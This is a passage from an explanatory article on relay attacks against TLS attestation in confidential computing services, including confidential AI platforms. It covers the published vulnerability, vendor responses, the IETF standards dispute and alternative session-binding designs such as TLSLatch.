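| Attestation nonce and early exporter | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| The researchers' repair | Holds | Holds | Fails |

Sardar (2026), in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, first announced the results in March and said that none of the seven binders met even G1. The later table lists the three binders that use an early exporter, a value that TLS derives from the client's first message, as meeting G1.

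### Why public values fail as binders

Take the binder that combines a nonce with the server's public key. An attacker who has stolen the matching private key can proceed as follows:

1. The client sends gˣ and a nonce n, and the attacker intercepts them.
2. The attacker opens a separate connection to the genuine server and passes on n.
3. The server returns a genuine report containing n and the hash of its public key.
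4. The attacker picks a secret z, sends gᶻ to the client along with the report, and signs the handshake with the stolen key.
5. The client finds the right measurement, nonce and key, and encrypts its data under keys derived from gˣᶻ.

The attacker knows z, so they can compute gˣᶻ and read the data. They can also forward the data to the genuine server and return its answer, so the user notices nothing. If the binder is only a nonce, the attack is easier because the report isn't tied to any key, and the attacker doesn't need to steal one from the TEE.

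The attack works because the attacker can see or forward everything in the binder. The nonce and the public key are not secret, and anyone who sees the client's first message can calculate the early exporter. The attacker can therefore get the genuine server to sign the values the client expects.

A binder derived from the shared secret does not have this weakness. The attacker shares gˣᶻ with the client and gᶻʸ with the genuine server. The server's report would contain a value derived from gᶻʸ, which would not match the value the client derives from gˣᶻ. The attacker knows both secrets but cannot make them equal or change the signed report.

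The researchers' repair uses this idea. In the version Sardar presented in 2025, the server derives the binder from the handshake's secret, the first two messages and the client's nonce. It also signs the handshake twice, once with its certified long-term key and once with the key the TEE generated. An analysis in ProVerif showed that the evidence is then tied to the same shared secret and handshake key on both sides, even if the attacker has stolen the TEE's signing key.

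The repair cannot meet G3 because of the order of messages. The server sends the report in message 3, but the application key depends on messages 1 to 5. To include a value derived from that key, the server would need the key before writing one of the messages that determine it. Sardar and colleagues conclude that attestation during the handshake may never meet G3 on its own. They consider this gap serious because the application key protects the user's data, while the handshake key protects only the end of the handshake.

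### How much the stolen key matters

Most of the affected services include the server's public key in the binder, so an attacker has to obtain the private key first. *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the flaw's entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists physical access, transient-execution attacks like Foreshadow, and side channels as ways to get it.

The entry concerns Cocos AI, a platform where several parties can compute on their combined data inside confidential VMs. In *TLS and TEEs*, its developers Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina accept the researchers' analysis but stress that an attacker must first break the TEE's isolation. Cocos AI also generates a new signing key for each connection, which leaves little time to steal it. But the developers concede that their protocol depends entirely on this key staying secret, and that attestation adds no protection once it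 leaks.

Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues mention other ways the key could leak. Someone may load it into the VM from outside, or the VM's random number generator may be faulty. For instance, some AMD Zen 5 processors could return insufficiently random numbers while reporting success. AMD's firmware signs whatever the guest puts in the report's data field without interpreting it, so a valid report cannot show how the guest generated a key or who else has a copy.

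An attacker who can read the signing key from a VM's memory may also be able to read y or the user's prompt, and then no binder helps. A faulty random number generator could also affect y. Binding the evidence to the session therefore helps most when the signing key is easier to steal than the rest of the VM's memory, for example because a server outside the TEE keeps a copy or the same key stays in use for months.

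### Affected services and proposals

The researchers first notified a vendor in October 2025 and informed the IETF in January 2026. The vulnerability database published CVE-2026-33697 on 26 March, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. By September the main results were:

| Service or design | What happened |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Acknowledged the flaw in versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 and redesigned the protocol in 0.9.0 |
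| Confidential Computing Consortium's demonstration code | Maintainers declared it vulnerable and archived it in July |
| TLS-a | Its authors withdrew the proposal on 23 July |
| Edgeless Systems' Contrast | The company published an advisory on relay attacks on 29 July; the researchers still list the product as vulnerable |
| Privasys' attested-TLS software | The company published advisories on 3 September and moved to attestation after the handshake the next day |
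| Meta's Private Processing | The researchers list an updated specification but consider it still vulnerable |

Meta originally used the client's TLS nonce as the binder, which made a relay possible without a key from the TEE. The updated specification uses a separate attestation nonce and the server's public key. This makes the attack harder but still meets none of the three goals in the researchers' table. Meta does not appear to have replied publicly. Trail of Bits' audit missed the relay attack, and one of the auditors told the researchers that the audit had not used formal methods.

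Cocos AI's redesign lets the server send its evidence over the established TLS connection, along with a value derived from that connection's secrets. According to Cocos AI's *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, this binds the evidence to the handshake key (the researchers' second level) and removes the flaw.

A good design can still fail if the client does not check the binder properly. In August, Cocos AI published two more advisories, both with a severity of 9.1. According to one, its software could accept evidence from an AMD machine even if the binder field was empty.

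Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues count 14 published advisories and vulnerability records, which cover fewer than 14 separate flaws. Three are for the same problem in Cocos AI, and five describe a failure to bind evidence to the session in different Privasys repositories. Another concerns Contrast's failure to detect some substituted software images, which seems to have little to do with TLS.

They also compare severity scores and call attested TLS "one of the weakest links in the ecosystem". BadRAM scored 5.3, and TEE.fail received no score because the vendors exclude physical attacks. The comparison shows little about the danger, since the relay attack on Cocos AI requires a stolen key, which attacks like TEE.fail can supply.

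### The dispute over the handshake

Some engineers still want attestation during the handshake. The main advantage is that the client can reject a machine before the connection is complete, without another round trip. Miladinovic and colleagues also point out that with later attestation, some application data may travel before the client has checked the evidence. A client can prevent this by sending nothing sensitive until the check succeeds.

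Several of TLS-a's authors are developing a successor, *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security* (2026), with a new binder and a procedure for repeating attestation on an open connection. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues object that the binder is still not derived from a shared secret. They also argue that services with long connections need a post-handshake procedure anyway to repeat attestation, and that using it for the first check too would be simpler. Sardar co-authored the rival proposal and so has an interest in the outcome.

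The dispute is taking place in the IETF's SEAT working group. Its charter, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, calls for a standard that binds attestation to a TLS 1.3 connection and keeps ordinary server authentication. The charter also commits the group to working with researchers on formal analysis while it writes the specification. According to Sardar, no earlier IETF working group had formal analysis in its charter.

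The charter does not exclude attestation during the handshake. According to IETF's *SEAT* minutes, an area director told participants at the group's November 2025 meeting to pick the best solution and said that nothing was excluded yet. But the charter forbids changes to existing TLS messages, which seems to rule out the researchers' repair, since it would require the server's signature message to carry two signatures.

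Attestation after the handshake fits the charter more easily. The server can include an exporter, a value that TLS derives from the finished session, in the report. Sardar and colleagues believe that this alone can meet G3. As of April 2026, they knew of no attacks on their proposal, but its formal analysis was still in progress.

Companies that sell confidential computing object more broadly. In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, written for Anjuna, which sells an alternative, Van Lare (2026) argues that the researchers broke one way of attaching evidence to a connection, not attestation itself or the hardware. This is correct, since every report in the relay attack is genuine. But users need to know who will receive their data, and they cannot learn that from a genuine report about another machine.

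Van Lare recommends attesting each enclave first, giving a shared secret only to those that pass, and using that secret to set up connections. The sender must encrypt the secret so that only the attested enclave can read it, which still requires checking that the evidence and the encryption key belong to the same machine. If one enclave later leaks the secret, an attacker can use it to impersonate the others.

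### Two ways to bind a session

*Separate but Together*, by Weinhold, Sardar and colleagues (2025), keeps the server's ordinary certificate and ties attestation to the secret of the current handshake. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, call this design TLS+RA and propose an alternative, TLSLatch, that works with existing applications:

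| | TLS+RA | TLSLatch |
|---|---|---|
| What the evidence covers | A value derived from the shared secret and the handshake | The server's public key-exchange value, gʸ |
| What has to change | The TLS library and the application | Neither; a separate program runs on each side |
| What an attacker must copy, besides stealing the certificate's key | y, separately for each connection | y, separately for each connection |
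| Second layer of encryption | No | No |

In TLSLatch, a program inside the confidential VM watches for the message in which the server sends gʸ and checks which local connection sent it. It then requests a report containing

b = H(server, group, gʸ)

where "server" marks the sender's role and "group" identifies the mathematical setting of the key exchange. On the user's computer, another program lets the client's first message through but holds back everything after it. It calculates b from the gʸ that the client received and releases the traffic only if the report matches. After that, it takes no part in the connection.

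A shared secret is apparently not the only way to make evidence specific to a session. The binder contains no shared secret, which seems to conflict with the argument of Sardar and colleagues, but gʸ belongs to the current key exchange. An attacker who forwards gʸ to the client cannot calculate gˣʸ without x or y, and an attacker who sends gᶻ instead cannot get a matching report, provided the VM attests only to values it generated itself. RA-TLS and TLS-a instead use the public half of a signing key, and anyone who steals the private half can sign their own key exchange.

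Gu, Chen and colleagues prove that an attacker who has stolen only the certificate's private key cannot read the client's data. For a random secret of ℓ bits, the attacker's chance of success is at most

2^(−ℓ) + a negligible amount

so the attacker does hardly better than by guessing. The proof is on paper, not machine-checked, and assumes that the VM's kernel, its TLS library and the observing program all work correctly. It covers only full handshakes. TLS can also resume an earlier session or send data in the very first message, and users of TLSLatch have to disable both features.

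In tests, a TLSLatch prototype ran on Hygon server processors with clients on Linux, Windows and macOS. Requests of 1 KB took 57–66% less time than with a gateway that carries TLS inside a second, attested tunnel. For 64 MB, TLSLatch was 44–82% faster than the method used by Alibaba Cloud's confidential AI service, which encrypts the data a second time.

An optional batch mode lets many connections share one attestation, but the client sends its data before the attestation check. The check can therefore detect a problem only after the data may have leaked.

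The paper also describes what an attacker needs against attested connections in general. Let T be the credential that identifies the service, R access to a running TEE that the client would accept, and B a copy of the private key that the evidence covers. Either of these combinations is enough:

T and R → the attacker can read the data

T and B → the attacker can read the data

If the evidence covers the certificate's own key, an attacker who steals that key gets both T and B. TLS+RA and TLSLatch separate the two, but neither stops an attacker who has T and R. That attacker holds the service's credential and controls an accepted TEE, so they can receive the connection there and read the data.

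Clients can make R harder to get by accepting fewer machines. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that an organisation endorse its own machines so that clients can reject all others. The paper argues that this prevents diversion and relay attacks if keys can leak only through physical attacks, which the organisation's own buildings are meant to prevent. That condition is doubtful because side channels, transient-execution attacks and flaws in the software inside the TEE can also expose keys.
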